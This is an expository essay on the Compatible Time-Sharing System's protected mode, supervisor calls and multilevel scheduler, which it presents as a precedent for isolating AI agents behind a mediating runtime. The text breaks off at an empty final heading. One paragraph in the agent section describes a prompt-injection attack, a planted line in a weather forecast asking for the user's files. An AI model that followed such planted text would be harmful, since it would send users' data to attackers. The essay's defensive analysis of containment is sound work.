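# CTSS's protected supervisor and multilevel scheduling as a precedent for isolating AI agents

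## CTSS, AI agents and the argument from precedent

The Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) was an operating system that Fernando Corbató and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began building in 1961. MIT ran it until 1973. It let many people use one large IBM computer at once, each from a typewriter terminal and each running programs that nobody else had checked. A privileged program, the supervisor (now called a kernel), controlled the machine. User programs could not alter the supervisor and had to go through it to read a file or type a line.

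AI agents pose a similar problem. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. Nobody can predict exactly what the model will output, and some of its output leads to actions such as deleting a file or sending an email. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) propose treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, with the software around the model as the kernel. Recent papers like this one argue from operating systems in general rather than from CTSS, so the detailed comparison with CTSS is a reconstruction. CTSS suits the comparison because it is early and simple. In his 1991 Turing Award lecture, *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, Corbató put the size of its first supervisor at about 22 kilobytes.

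### From batch jobs to time-sharing

Before CTSS, the MIT Computation Center ran programs in batches. Users handed in their programs on punched cards, and a small auxiliary computer copied many users' cards onto magnetic tape. The main computer read one job at a time from the tape, ran it, and wrote the results to a second tape for printing. Van Vleck (2025), one of the CTSS programmers, recalls in the memoir *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* that each job had the entire machine while it ran, including all 32K words of memory and every channel to the tapes and other devices. A small monitor routine stayed in memory with the job and ended it if it exceeded its time estimate. Running programs hardly needed protection from one another, since no two users' jobs were in memory together.

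In *A Quick Service Computer*, a memo dated 1 January 1959, McCarthy (1959) put the Center's response time at between 3 and 36 hours. A trivial typing mistake could abort a job and make the programmer wait through another round. Corbató compared the experience to leaving clothes at a laundromat.

John McCarthy, then on the MIT faculty, also calculated that batch debugging wasted computer time. In a typical three-minute debugging run, the IBM 704 could execute about seven million instructions, enough to run each instruction in a typical 500-instruction program 14,000 times. A programmer stepping through the program at the console would usually need to run each instruction no more than ten times. Most of the excess went into converting data between formats and into reading and writing cards and tape. Some went into dumps, which were printed listings of the machine's memory. A programmer who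 would wait a day for the next look had to print perhaps 1,000 registers to read 20, because he couldn't know beforehand which 20 he would need.

McCarthy wanted programmers to work at a keyboard and get a response in about one second, and guessed that they would then finish their work five times faster. But people at keyboards spend most of their time thinking, and a machine of this class was too expensive to sit idle (a 7094, which later ran CTSS, cost about $3.5 million). So the computer had to serve other people during the pauses.

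"Time-sharing" had two meanings at the time, and Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, separated them. One was keeping different parts of the hardware busy with different tasks, which serves the efficiency of the machine. Theirs was several people using the computer at once, which serves the efficiency of the people. The supervisor runs each user's program in turn for a short burst, often enough that everyone gets a turn within about a fifth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. With *n* people active, each sees on average 1/*n* of the machine's effective speed. That is tolerable during debugging, when each response needs little computation. (CTSS came to use a more elaborate scheduler than this simple rotation.)

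The word "Compatible" in CTSS's name referred to the old batch work and, according to Van Vleck, had two senses. The existing batch system could run under CTSS as a "background" user, nearly as fast as on the bare machine, and most programs compiled for batch could also run in the "foreground", from a terminal. According to *The Compatible Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and colleagues, 1963), the system's first manual, the Center had about 400 research users and a similar number of students. CTSS was made compatible so that its first version would not have to satisfy all of them immediately. Compatibility also made protection harder, because the supervisor had to contain programs written as if they had the whole computer to themselves, and the 7090's protection against stray input and output was weak. The group had to write a program, described in the manual as "intricate", to analyze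 and monitor the older software's input and output.

### From the 1961 demonstration to the 1973 shutdown

Corbató started the project in the spring of 1961 with two of the Center's programmers, Marjorie Daggett (then Merwin) and Robert Daley. By November they could demonstrate a prototype on an IBM 709. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biographical page, *Fernando Jose Corbató*, they took 5K words of memory from the standard operating system to make room for a tiny operating system of their own, which managed four typewriters, each with a tape drive. The 1962 paper instead describes three typewriter users and a fourth, passive user in the background.

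That paper, which Corbató's group presented at a conference in May 1962, described the system as already converted to the newer IBM 7090. The group wrote this expecting it to be true by the time of the talk, but the system did not run on the 7090 until that autumn, according to the IEEE Computer Society. A note in a later transcription of the paper attributes the delay to trouble converting the equipment.

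The 709 prototype of CTSS, demonstrated in November 1961, protected users from one another crudely, by keeping only one user's program in memory at a time. Hardware memory protection came with the modified 7090. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that time-sharing was possible, but CTSS's precedent for containing programs begins with the 7090 system.

Limited service to MIT users on the 7090 began in May 1963. That October, Project MAC, an MIT laboratory with funding from the Defense Department's research agency, received its own IBM 7094, and the Computation Center began standard CTSS service on a second 7094 in 1965. MIT returned one of the machines to IBM in 1968. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, an anniversary volume (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011), gives two dates for the shutdown of the other, May 1973 in one chapter and 20 July 1973 in the next. The July date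 is more reliable because Van Vleck was present at the shutdown.

### How an agent works

Four terms are enough to describe an agent. The model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The context is the single sequence of text that the model reads, containing instructions, user requests and tool results. The runtime (some papers say harness) is the ordinary software that builds the context, runs the model on it, and acts on the output. A tool call is structured output from the model that names a tool and its arguments, and the runtime carries it out.

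Pirch and colleagues trace one request through the loop. A user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

1. The runtime gathers its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and stored notes such as the user's location. It joins these to the request to form the context.
2. It runs the model on this text. The output is a tool call to a weather service.
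3. The runtime parses the call, contacts the service, and appends the forecast to the context.
4. It runs the model again on the longer text. This time the output is a call that writes a spreadsheet file. The runtime writes the file and appends the result.
5. The loop stops when the model's output marks the task as complete, or when the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. The runtime then sends the user a closing message.

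Commercial agents follow the same pattern. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, feeds the model's intermediate reasoning and tool calls back into the prompt. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt lengthens as the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the limit on this growth, the context window, which is the maximum amount of text that one run of the model can take in and produce.

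In this loop the model only emits text, and the runtime contacts the weather service and writes the file. This division of labor is the basis for the comparison with CTSS, where a user program had to access the disk through a supervisor call, an explicit request for the supervisor to do the work. Pirch and colleagues set out the correspondence in a table that matches tools to system calls (the modern name for supervisor calls) and the context to a program's memory.

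The precedent fits less closely for the untrusted party, which in CTSS was a program, a definite list of instructions that a user had chosen to load. An agent's behavior depends on the model and everything in its context, which may include text from people the user has never met.

In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In the weather example, the attack would succeed if the forecast included an added line asking for the user's files and the model then produced a tool call that sent them. Pirch and colleagues regard prompt injection as one of several risks, which also include malicious extensions that users install themselves.

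### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument from CTSS to agents runs as follows.

1. Isolation: the untrusted program cannot alter its supervisor.
2. Mediation: every effect that the program has on the outside world passes through the supervisor.
3. Preemption: the supervisor can always take the processor back, with or without the program's consent.
4. Separability: the parties to be kept apart occupy separate memory.
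5. Authority: the supervisor can judge a request from who is asking and what they ask for.

Therefore an untrusted program can do only what policy allows.

The first two premises depend on each other. CTSS kept the supervisor in one memory bank and user programs in another, and a user program that reached outside its allotted range caused a trap, a forced transfer of control to the supervisor. This memory protection was not enough by itself. The 1962 paper pointed out that a user could have an input device read words in over somebody else's program, without the user's own program ever touching forbidden memory. CTSS therefore trapped every input or output instruction that a user program issued. In *CTSS Technical Notes*, a description of the system for its programmers, Saltzer states the resulting rule that users had to do all their input and output through calls to the supervisor. Mediation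 also depends on isolation, because a program that can rewrite the supervisor can delete the checks.

Preemption deals with a program that makes no requests but never stops running. In *The Problem of a Time-Sharing Operator System*, McCarthy (1959) also listed "recovery from stops and loops" among the main difficulties and proposed an alarm clock outside the program's control. CTSS had such a clock, and by 1963 it could interrupt the running program about every 200 milliseconds.

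Separability concerns the relations between users. A supervisor can keep one person's program away from another person's data only if it can locate both. CTSS used a pair of block numbers to mark the edges of the running program's memory, and the program was not allowed to access anything beyond them.

The authority premise is easy to overlook because it caused so little difficulty in CTSS. Users identified themselves when they logged in, and programs requested services by name. Saltzer calls the supervisor "context-free". Given a command, it looked up the name, loaded the matching program and started it, with no information about what the program was for. Saltzer recounts in *Fernando J. Corbató 1926-2019* that Corbató added passwords and permissions when users began to share files. These also concerned the user's identity and the thing requested. The system did not take into account why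 a user wanted a file, and the fifth premise amounts to the claim that it did not need to.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion is strong because it does not depend on the program behaving correctly. McCarthy expected "a continuously changing population of programs, most of which are erroneous", so a scheme that worked only for correct programs would have been useless to him. Similarly, developers cannot show that a model will always behave well, but isolation would limit its actions even when it behaves badly. If one premise fails, the others may still be enough to restrict what an agent can do, but the general conclusion no longer follows.

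MIT built CTSS for fallible colleagues who shared a machine. McCarthy thought people worried too much about one program destroying another. He wanted to reduce the risk to the level users already accepted from operator mistakes and machine faults, and was willing to rely partly on good programming habits to do so. According to the 1963 manual, the protection hardware was meant to avoid "fatal conflicts" between the supervisor and its users, and Corbató later spoke of keeping programs from "trampling over one another". Van Vleck describes an instruction that froze the 7094 when a program pointed it at itself. An operator then had to reset the machine by hand, and everyone logged in lost their work. The defense was to warn people not to use the instruction. When someone did, the system programmers identified them from a memory dump and complained to them.

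*Implementation of Security Concepts in a Large-Scale System*, a paper on CTSS's successor Multics, mentions several attempts by users to interfere with the operation of CTSS, so not every user was merely careless. Still, these users were members of a research community, with programmer numbers and offices nearby. An AI agent may read text that a stranger wrote to take control of the agent. The precedent depends on whether the five premises hold under those conditions.

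## Protected mode and the supervisor call

The first version of CTSS kept the supervisor and one user program at a time in the same memory of about 32,000 words. According to Corbató and colleagues' 1962 paper, the supervisor had the lower 5,000 words and users had the upper 27,000. At 36 bits per word, the supervisor's share was about 22 kilobytes, the figure Corbató later gave. To change users, the supervisor copied the current program to magnetic tape and read the next one from another tape.

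This kept users' programs apart but did not protect the supervisor, which stayed in memory next to whichever program was running. On the IBM 709, a program that computed a wrong address could overwrite the supervisor. The 709 did have an interrupt facility, which was an off-the-shelf change IBM made for the group, according to Walden and Van Vleck. This let the supervisor take the processor back from a running program if the program had not already damaged the supervisor.

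In its 1962 list of hardware problems, Corbató's group asked for a mode that protected memory while a user program ran, a way to run the same program from different places in memory, and a trap on every input or output instruction that a user program issued. MIT's 7090 received all three as a special modification.

### Two memory banks and a protected mode

CTSS depended on several features that IBM engineered, for a price, outside its standard product. Van Vleck lists an interval timer, a set of memory boundary and relocation registers, and a second bank of memory. Together they gave the 7094 two modes of operation. The supervisor ran in normal mode, with access to the whole machine. User programs ran in protected mode, where they could access only their own memory and could not execute certain instructions.

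The second bank was another storage unit of 32,768 words. According to IBM's *Additional Core Storage* (1963), the computer referred to only one of the two units, core A or core B, in each operating cycle. In one setting a program could address both units, and in the other only one. CTSS kept its supervisor in core A and its user programs in core B. Addresses had 15 bits, just enough for 32,768 words, so a program restricted to core B could not address a word in core A without first changing the setting, which protected mode did not allow.

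A second boundary ran inside core B. Corbató and colleagues explain in the 1963 manual that the hardware treated memory as blocks of 256 words, with 128 blocks to a bank. Two seven-bit protection registers held the block numbers that bounded the running program. If a program of 5,000 words starts at the bottom of core B, it needs 20 blocks, numbered 0 to 19, and the supervisor sets the registers to match. If the program then tries to store a number in word 6,000, which is in block 23, the processor traps to the supervisor. Because the bounds can fall only on the edges of blocks, the program can also use the 120 words left over at the end of block 19.

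The supervisor set these registers in normal mode, then switched to protected mode just before jumping to the user's program. The switch and the jump were separate supervisor instructions, so if relocation, which alters every address, had begun immediately, it would have altered the jump's address. IBM's bulletin *7090 7094 Multiprogramming Package* describes a short delay that prevents this. After the instruction that loads the relocation register, the processor executes one more instruction before relocation begins. If that instruction is one of a few used to set up the machine, the delay lasts one instruction longer, which leaves room for the jump.

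The return to normal mode had no such grace period. A violation restored normal mode and at the same moment transferred control to the supervisor in core A. The protection held because the two happened together. A user program could easily cause a return to normal mode by breaking any of the rules, but it lost control of the processor in doing so.

The mode and the registers supplied the protection. Saltzer valued the physical separation of the two memory banks because it greatly simplified the programming inside the supervisor, but he did not think it was essential. The order of events supports him. In 1962 Corbató's group described the protection feature on a 7090 with a single memory. They argued for adding a second bank for the sake of compatibility, because programs written for a 7090 with all 32,000 words did not fit in the 27,000 that the supervisor left over.

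### How a device could get around the bounds

The protection registers limited the addresses that a user's program could use while the main processor executed it. Input and output instead went through the 7094's several data channels, which were in effect small separate processors. Once the main processor had started a channel, the channel ran its own simple program to move words between a device and memory, and interrupted the main processor when it finished.

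Suppose a user's program starts a channel reading 1,000 words from tape into the program's own memory. The request is within bounds. Before the tape has delivered all the words, the user's turn ends, and the supervisor replaces the program with another user's. The channel continues to write to the same addresses, which now contain the second user's program. Keeping only one user in memory at a time does not prevent this, because both programs use the same part of memory in turn.

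For this reason protected mode needed a list of forbidden instructions as well as bounds. The manual names three groups:

- instructions concerned with input or output
- instructions that changed the mode or the choice of memory bank
- instructions that reset the protection or relocation registers

These are now called privileged instructions. Restricting the first group closed the path through the channels. Restricting the other two protected the bounds, since a program that could reset its own protection registers could remove them. The list was incomplete because it omitted XEC, the instruction that could freeze the machine.

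A user program could sometimes get the result of a forbidden instruction by asking the supervisor for it. For example, a program couldn't change its protection registers, but it could request more memory, and the supervisor would then change the registers on its behalf. The supervisor could check the request before acting on it, whereas the processor would have carried out the instruction unconditionally. In the manual's second edition, Corbató and colleagues list routines for reading and setting a program's memory bound alongside routines for typing, files, tapes and timers.

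### Relocation and the virtual machine

IBM supplied relocation together with memory protection. Relocation let a program return to a different place in memory for its next turn if its old place was no longer free. The relocation register held a seven-bit block number that the processor added to every memory address as the program ran. With the register set to 40, a reference to word 300 went to word 10,540, because 40 blocks of 256 words are 10,240 words. To move a program, the supervisor copied it and changed the block number.

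Adjusting the addresses inside the program would not have worked. A loader can do that before a program first starts, when it can identify which words contain addresses. Once running, the program may compute more addresses and leave them in its data or in the processor's registers, where they look like any other numbers. Corbató's group gave the example of the accumulator, the main arithmetic register, whose contents the supervisor had no way to determine how to relocate. A relocation register avoids this problem because the program's own addresses never change.

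Relocation by itself protects nothing, since adding 40 blocks to a wrong address yields another wrong address. CTSS made little use of it at first. In 1963 the system still kept only one user program in memory at a time, and the group was considering several ways to keep more. It later adopted an algorithm called the "onion skin". When a small program ran after a large one, the supervisor moved out only as much of the large program as it had to and left the rest in core B. Two users' words were then in memory together, and the protection registers had to keep the small program away from what remained of the large one. Van Vleck explains the registers by the time this saved, because the supervisor no longer had to move 32K words to the drum for every job. (A drum was a rotating magnetic store, faster than the disk.)

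He uses the term "virtual machine" for what each user received. In the version of his account that he and Walden published, there were up to about 30 of these, each behaving like a 7094 for the program running in it. The processor executed the program's instructions directly and at full speed, and the supervisor did nothing until a trap occurred. Each virtual machine also had one instruction that a real 7094 lacked, which called the supervisor. The supervisor simulated some hardware features. For example, it alone controlled the real interval timer, but it could simulate one for each user.

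The virtual machines resembled a real 7094 except in their access to devices. One virtual machine, reserved for the old batch system, had access to tape drives and a full 32K of memory. The others had to do input and output through supervisor calls, which meant changing older software. The compiler for MAD, a programming language from the University of Michigan, was nearly the same in batch and at a terminal, but the terminal version needed new input and output routines. IBM's FORTRAN II compiler was too complicated to convert, so terminal users who wrote in FORTRAN had a command that translated their programs into MAD and compiled the result.

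### Three ways into core A

The supervisor was idle in core A while a user program ran. Saltzer describes three events that could give it the processor.

The most common interruption was probably a keystroke. Each typed character went by telephone line to an IBM 7750, a separate communications computer, and from there through a data channel into a buffer in the 7094's memory. The channel then caused a trap. A small supervisor routine picked up the character, converted it to a standard code, and put it in a common pool with the user's number. The pool held about 600 characters for 30 users. The interrupted program then resumed.

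The second event was the clock trap. At each trap, the supervisor sorted the pooled characters into messages for each user, noted any commands that people had finished typing, and called the scheduler to decide whether the current program should keep running.

Both of these traps could come at any point in a program, and the program did not cause them. A protection violation, by contrast, resulted from something the program did. Saltzer calls it "(presumably) intentional", and the qualifier is apt because the processor trapped in the same way whether a program had strayed out of bounds by mistake or was calling the supervisor. The designers used the trap they needed for errors to handle requests as well. If the violation fitted an agreed pattern, the supervisor treated it as a call.

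### Typing a line, step by step

A call that types a line at the user's terminal shows the pattern most clearly. The supervisor routine WRFLXA typed the text exactly as given, while a companion routine, WRFLX, removed trailing blanks and added a carriage return. Van Vleck gives the instructions for the call, and Saltzer describes the supervisor's side.

1. The program has its text ready in core B. It executes `TSX ADDR,4`, the 7094's ordinary way of jumping to a subroutine. The processor jumps to the word labeled ADDR and keeps a record in index register 4 of where it came from.
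2. ADDR contains the instruction `TIA =HWRFLXA`. TIA is a jump into core A. The rest stands for the address of a word that contains the letters WRFLXA. At six bits per character, a six-letter name exactly fills one 36-bit word.
3. A program in core B may not execute TIA. The processor does not make the jump. It returns to normal mode and takes its next instruction from core A, where the supervisor's trap interpreter begins to run.
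4. The trap interpreter saves the contents of the program's registers. It then fetches the instruction that caused the trap and the word to which the instruction points. It finds the name WRFLXA among the supervisor's entry points and jumps to the routine.
5. The routine copies the text into a buffer in core A, and the supervisor converts the characters to the code for that user's kind of terminal. If the 7750 has room, the supervisor sends them on to be typed.
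6. The supervisor leaves through a common exit routine, RSTCPU, which checks whether the user's time has run out. If there is time left, it restores the registers, and the program continues in protected mode from the point after its call.

Van Vleck remembers the trap interpreter as a module named PMTI. Saltzer's 1965 notes list it as PMTA and give its size in octal, equivalent to 2,660 words.

In step 2 the program supplied a name rather than an address, as an agent does in a tool call, and the supervisor decided where TIA went in core A. This was safer because a program that could jump to any word in core A could have entered a routine halfway through, after the instructions that checked the request. Names also let the staff rearrange the supervisor without changing users' programs. In two years of service CTSS worked with more than seven varieties of terminal and several arrangements of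 disks and drums, and Corbató's group credited the design of this interface with shielding the average user from most of those changes.

Step 5 could fail for lack of room. The 7750 could hold 10,000 characters waiting to be typed. If *N* of them were already in use, the supervisor let each user have at most

(10,000 − *N*) / 4

characters there. With 2,000 in use, one user's limit was 2,000, and with 6,000 in use it fell to 1,000. A program that asked for more went into a waiting state until space became available. One program printing without end could therefore not fill the buffer and silence everybody else's terminal. Since all typing went through a supervisor call, the supervisor could ration it in this way as well as carry it out.

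The check in step 6 exists because a clock trap could arrive while the supervisor was in the middle of a call. If the clock routine had changed users at that moment, the next user's program might have called the same supervisor routine before the first call finished, which the routines could not handle. The clock routine therefore never changed users when it had interrupted core A. It set a switch in memory to record that a change was due and let the call finish. RSTCPU checked the switch as the call ended and made the change then. A program could overrun its time slightly by making a supervisor call, but it could not use the call to keep the processor.

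Saltzer's flow chart of RSTCPU shows the routine checking whether the user has interrupted the program. The user could therefore stop a program from the terminal even if the signal arrived during a supervisor call.

### A supervisor that worked from names

The supervisor had to contain the routine for typing a line because user programs could not reach the terminals directly. But most of what people did with CTSS did not need to be in the supervisor. Compilers and assemblers, for example, were commands, which were ordinary programs stored on the disk.

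The supervisor was "context-free", in Saltzer's word, even toward a compiler such as MAD. It had only a directory entry with the command's name and starting location. When the user's turn came, it read the compiler from the disk into core B and started it. The compiler then ran as the user's program, subject to the same bounds and barred from the same instructions as any program the user wrote.

Some commands, such as a debugging command, instead jumped to a routine already loaded with the user's own program. These were still context-free, since the supervisor needed only a name and a location. LOGIN, LOGOUT and SAVE were part of the supervisor and ran in core A because they dealt with the supervisor's own records. Saltzer concedes that these three were not strictly context-free.

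A mistake in a command could do no more damage than a mistake in a user's own program, so nobody had to inspect the MAD compiler before letting other people run it. Users also wrote commands. By 1965 the publicly available programs on CTSS had grown from perhaps 50,000 instructions to between 400,000 and 1,000,000 words, and users had written much of that code. The supervisor had to fit in the 32,768 words of core A, so it was less than a tenth of the total.

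The supervisor was no longer small by the standard of 1962. The module sizes in Saltzer's notes add up to more than 24,000 words, including tables and buffers, or about five times the original allotment. The disk control module alone was nearly as large as the entire first supervisor. Saltzer compared the undertaking to developing a completely new compiler system. All of this code ran in normal mode, so an error in any part of it could in principle undo the protection that the hardware gave to the rest.

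The supervisor's files on disk also had to be protected. CTSS stored copies of the supervisor's modules there under a special user number and loaded them into core A each time the system started. This let programmers replace a faulty module with an older version by changing one control card. But a user who managed to write to those files could have changed the supervisor loaded at the next start without touching core A. The disk module protected against this by handling every disk request and keeping a separate directory for each user. It treated requests from the supervisor and from user programs the same way, and the supervisor had no other way to use the disk.

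The software depended on the processor doing what its manual specified. In the autumn of 1965, the Computation Center's 7094 kept crashing, and nobody could explain why. IBM's diagnostics found no fault, and its engineers insisted that the machine was fine. Two programmers finally loaded a simple test loop from a single card, and after about ten minutes it began to count errors. Van Vleck remembers that when a big enough truck drove past the building, two instructions that tested an index register in opposite ways sometimes swapped behavior, but only in one of the two memory banks.

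## Preemption and multilevel scheduling in CTSS

At each clock trap the supervisor either let the current program continue or chose another to run. The system that Corbató and colleagues described in 1962 used a rule close to simple rotation. The supervisor ran newly typed commands first, then gave each working program in turn one quantum, the shortest period for which it tried to run a program. The background batch user ran only when nobody at a typewriter had work waiting. The group considered this adequate for a few users, but in the same paper they explained why it would fail with more and proposed a replacement.

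### Why rotation collapses

Rotation, usually called round-robin, works well while all the active programs fit in memory, because switching between them then takes almost no time. If each program is 5,000 words long, six fit in a memory of 32,000 words, and with a quantum of 0.2 seconds each gets a turn every 1.2 seconds.

When a seventh user arrives, the supervisor has to swap programs, copying one out to disk and another in. *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems* (Scherr, 1965) gives the transfer time of CTSS's disk as 66.6 microseconds a word. At that rate a swap takes about 0.67 seconds, more than three times the quantum, not counting the time needed to move the disk's arm. Because programs run in rotation, the one that ran longest ago is also the next to run, so if the supervisor removes that program, every turn begins with a swap. A full round then takes about 6.1 seconds, five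 times as long as with six users, and the processor is idle for more than three-quarters of that time.

A longer quantum wastes less time on swapping, but a request that needs a hundredth of a second may have to wait behind several long turns. In *Computer scheduling methods and their countermeasures*, Coffman and Kleinrock (1968) reported that both analysis and experience had confirmed that, for a given swap time and load, performance deteriorated sharply once the quantum fell below a certain range.

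### The 1962 algorithm

Corbató designed an algorithm that varies the length of a turn. It keeps several queues, or levels, numbered from 0, with lower numbers having higher priority. A program's starting level depends on how long it takes to swap. Measured in quanta, this time is *w_p*/*w_q*, where *w_p* is the number of words in the program and *w_q* is the number of words that the machine can move both out and in during one quantum.

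1. A program enters at the lowest level *k* for which 2^*k* is at least *w_p*/*w_q*. If its swap takes five quanta, for example, it enters at level 3, because 2^3 is 8 and 2^2 is only 4.
2. The supervisor takes the program at the head of the lowest-numbered queue that is not empty, and runs it for up to 2^*k* quanta.
3. If the program responds to its user within that time, it leaves the queues. Its next request enters at the level for its size.
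4. If it has not responded, it goes to the end of the queue at level *k* + 1, where its next turn will be twice as long.
5. If a program arrives at a lower-numbered level during a turn, the supervisor stops the current program, returns it to the head of its own queue, and runs the newcomer.
6. If a program asks for more memory or gives some up, it goes to the end of the queue for its new size.

The entry level in step 1 has to be rounded up for the algorithm to achieve the efficiency that the group claimed for it. The 1962 paper describes its formula as using an "integral part", which ordinarily means rounding down. If a program's swap takes three quanta, the base-2 logarithm of 3 is about 1.58. Rounding down to level 1 would give the program two quanta of running for three of swapping, while rounding up to level 2 gives it four.

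With that rounding, a program that completes its turn runs for at least as long as its swap took, so the processor spends at least half its time on users' programs. As Corbató's group also put it, with *n* active users, each gets a computing speed no worse than if there were 2*n* users and all their programs were in memory. Adjusting the entry formula could change the one-half minimum.

Step 5 weakens this guarantee, because the one-half bound applies only to turns that run to their full length. A program that takes eight quanta to load may lose the processor after running for one, which makes the efficiency of that turn one-ninth. Saltzer later acknowledged that preemption could bring the system below its nominal efficiency.

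Long computations run more efficiently as they continue. The program with a five-quantum swap spends 5/13 of its first turn, or 38 percent, on swapping. If it's still running at level 6, where a turn is 64 quanta, the proportion is 7 percent, and at level 8 it is below 2 percent. The design sets the highest level where this overhead is acceptably small. A long program has to work its way up to these long turns, which the group considered important because many programs that ought to run for an hour fail in the first second.

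### How long a user might wait

The algorithm also bounds the response time. Suppose that *N* programs are waiting at level *k*, and that each can respond within one turn. Each takes at most 2^*k* quanta to swap and at most 2^*k* quanta to run. If a quantum lasts *q* seconds, even the last of them responds within

2 × *N* × 2^*k* × *q* seconds.

This holds only for levels that get service. Suppose that *N* users at level *k* each receive a response and make another request *t_u* seconds later. If *N* × 2^*k* × *q* is at least *t_u*, the first user is back by the time the last has finished. The queue at level *k* then never empties, so a program at level *k* + 1 never runs. Corbató's group accepted this. They wanted service to degrade gradually as the load grew, starting with the users whose programs were largest or ran longest, and under enough load those users would get no service.

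A third bound compares the algorithm with round-robin in the case least favorable to it, when all programs stay in memory and there is no swapping to reduce. If ten equal programs enter level 0 together, the last in the queue is ready to respond just as it starts its turn at level 3. By then, each of the ten programs has run for 1, 2 and 4 quanta, for a total of 70 quanta. The nine programs ahead of the last one have also run for 8 quanta each at level 3, which adds 72, so the last program waits 142 quanta.

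The program has computed for only 7 quanta, and round-robin would give all ten programs 7 quanta each in 70 quanta. The ratio is 142 to 70, or slightly more than two. This slightly overstates the multilevel algorithm's disadvantage. If the program needs any part of an eighth quantum, round-robin also makes it wait for the nine others first, and the comparison is 142 to 79.

By contrast, if the program at the head of the queue needs exactly 7 quanta, it finishes at the end of its turn at level 2, after 34 quanta. Under round-robin it would finish after 61.

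Counting swap time further improves the multilevel algorithm's results relative to round-robin, because it begins 40 turns where round-robin begins 80 and so needs half as many swaps. If each turn begins with a swap that takes one quantum, the first program finishes after 55 quanta under the multilevel algorithm and 122 under round-robin. The last program starts its final turn later under the multilevel algorithm, after 182 quanta instead of 159.

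### Four users and 32 seconds

Corbató's group applied these bounds to their own IBM 7090, requiring that even a program of the maximum size, 32,000 words, always get some service. They concluded that the machine could support four users and that a trivial reply would take at most 32 seconds.

The disk's speed explains most of this. At 66.6 microseconds a word, exchanging two programs of 32,000 words takes about 4.3 seconds, and each program must then run for about as long again. Four users at 8.6 seconds each make a round of 34 seconds, close to the group's figure. The estimate also implicitly assumes that a user takes about 16 seconds or more to come back with another request, because four turns of a little over four seconds have to fit into that time.

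The disk moved words at only 3.3 percent of the rate the memory could accept. The group calculated that a fast drum, like those in the SAGE air-defense system, would serve 120 users, 30 times as many, with the same response times. The total computing shared among them would not increase. The group advised considerable caution about all these numbers, because nobody yet knew how large users' programs would be, how much computing they would need, or how long people would think between requests.

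### The rules that CTSS ran

By the time Saltzer described the system in 1965, the scheduler was a separate module of the supervisor. It decided who should run and for how long, while other modules did the swapping and restarting, so the staff could replace the scheduling policy without changing those modules. They wrote the scheduler in MAD rather than in assembly language. Saltzer presented its rules as one typical policy, and perhaps not the best.

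The basic scheme remained, typically with nine levels numbered 0 to 8. A program at level *k* could run for 2^*k* quanta before moving down in priority. Scherr gives the quantum as half a second, so a turn lasted 2 seconds at level 2, 4 seconds at level 3 and 128 seconds at level 8. Commands of up to 4,096 words started at level 2, and larger ones started at level 3. Clock traps divided each turn into bursts of 200 milliseconds, and the scheduler could switch to another program after each burst.

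Preemption was less abrupt than in the 1962 design. A new program with higher priority displaced the running program only if the running program had already run for longer than the new one's turn would last. For example, suppose a program at level 5 has a 16-second turn, and a small command arrives at level 2 with a 2-second turn. If the program has already run for 3 seconds, it loses the processor at the next clock trap. If it has run for only half a second, it continues until it has run for 2 seconds. The command waits slightly longer, but the supervisor avoids removing a program it has just loaded. The supervisor also charged the user who displaced another program for the time spent removing it.

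To deal with starvation, a new rule moved a program up one level after it had waited 60 seconds without running. A program at level 8 could reach level 1 in seven minutes, which put it ahead of every newly typed command. But turns were shorter at higher levels, and at level 1 the program ran for one second before moving down again. Under heavy load, a long computation could therefore depend on short turns several minutes apart.

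The batch system was still last in the queue, but the staff could now guarantee it a percentage of the machine, and it preempted other programs whenever it fell behind that share. An operator could also press keys on the console to give it the whole machine for as long as necessary.

### Whether a program could earn priority

Users of the older batch system supplied an estimate of how long each job would take, but CTSS did not need one. Corbató's group wrote that a program's level depended on its performance and size "rather than on the declarations (or hopes) of each user". The supervisor measured running time with its own clock and had each program's size from the memory bounds it had set.

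Coffman and Kleinrock show why this was valuable. If users state their jobs' running times in advance, running the shortest job first gives a lower average waiting time than any method that ignores those times. But users can then understate the times to get ahead. A multilevel scheduler approximates the same preference for short jobs without relying on users' estimates, because any job that uses up its turn moves down a level, even if its user said it would be short.

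Behavior can also mislead a scheduler. In the usual method, according to Coffman and Kleinrock, a user divides a long job into many small ones, ideally of one quantum each, so that every piece enters with the priority of a short job. They conclude that this is effective against both round-robin and multilevel queues.

When a CTSS program waited for a line of input, it left the queues, and when the line arrived it got a new level based on the program's size. Saltzer says the scheduler ignored the program's past running time because the policy was meant to give a good response to each interaction. A user could therefore keep a long calculation at level 2 by having it request a line of input after every two seconds of computing and pressing the carriage return each time. Under the common textbook rule, described in *Scheduling* (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2008), a program that gives up the processor early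 keeps its level and receives a new allotment of time, but in CTSS such a program could move back up to a higher level.

A program could get the same result without its user's help by printing enough text to fill its share of the output buffers, since it also got a new level after waiting for output. But the terminals typed about ten characters a second, so the program might have to wait many seconds to gain a two-second turn. The designers had blocked easier methods. According to Scherr, a program that put itself to sleep for a fixed time woke at its old level. A program that issued a new command got its old level or the level for the new command's size, whichever had the lower priority.

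The clearest evidence that users adapted to the scheduler is that their average program size fell from 9,000 to 6,000 words over three months in the summer of 1964. Scherr attributes the drop to a policy that penalized large programs. In this case, users who tried to "beat the system" did what its designers wanted, because smaller programs were quicker to swap. Scherr adds that if every user could adapt perfectly, all would have the same priority and the scheduler would behave as a simple round-robin.

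A program that returned from a wait went to the end of the queue at its new level, which limited the damage from such tactics. It could gain an undeserved place among the short jobs, but it couldn't use these rules to keep those jobs from getting the processor.

### What Scherr measured

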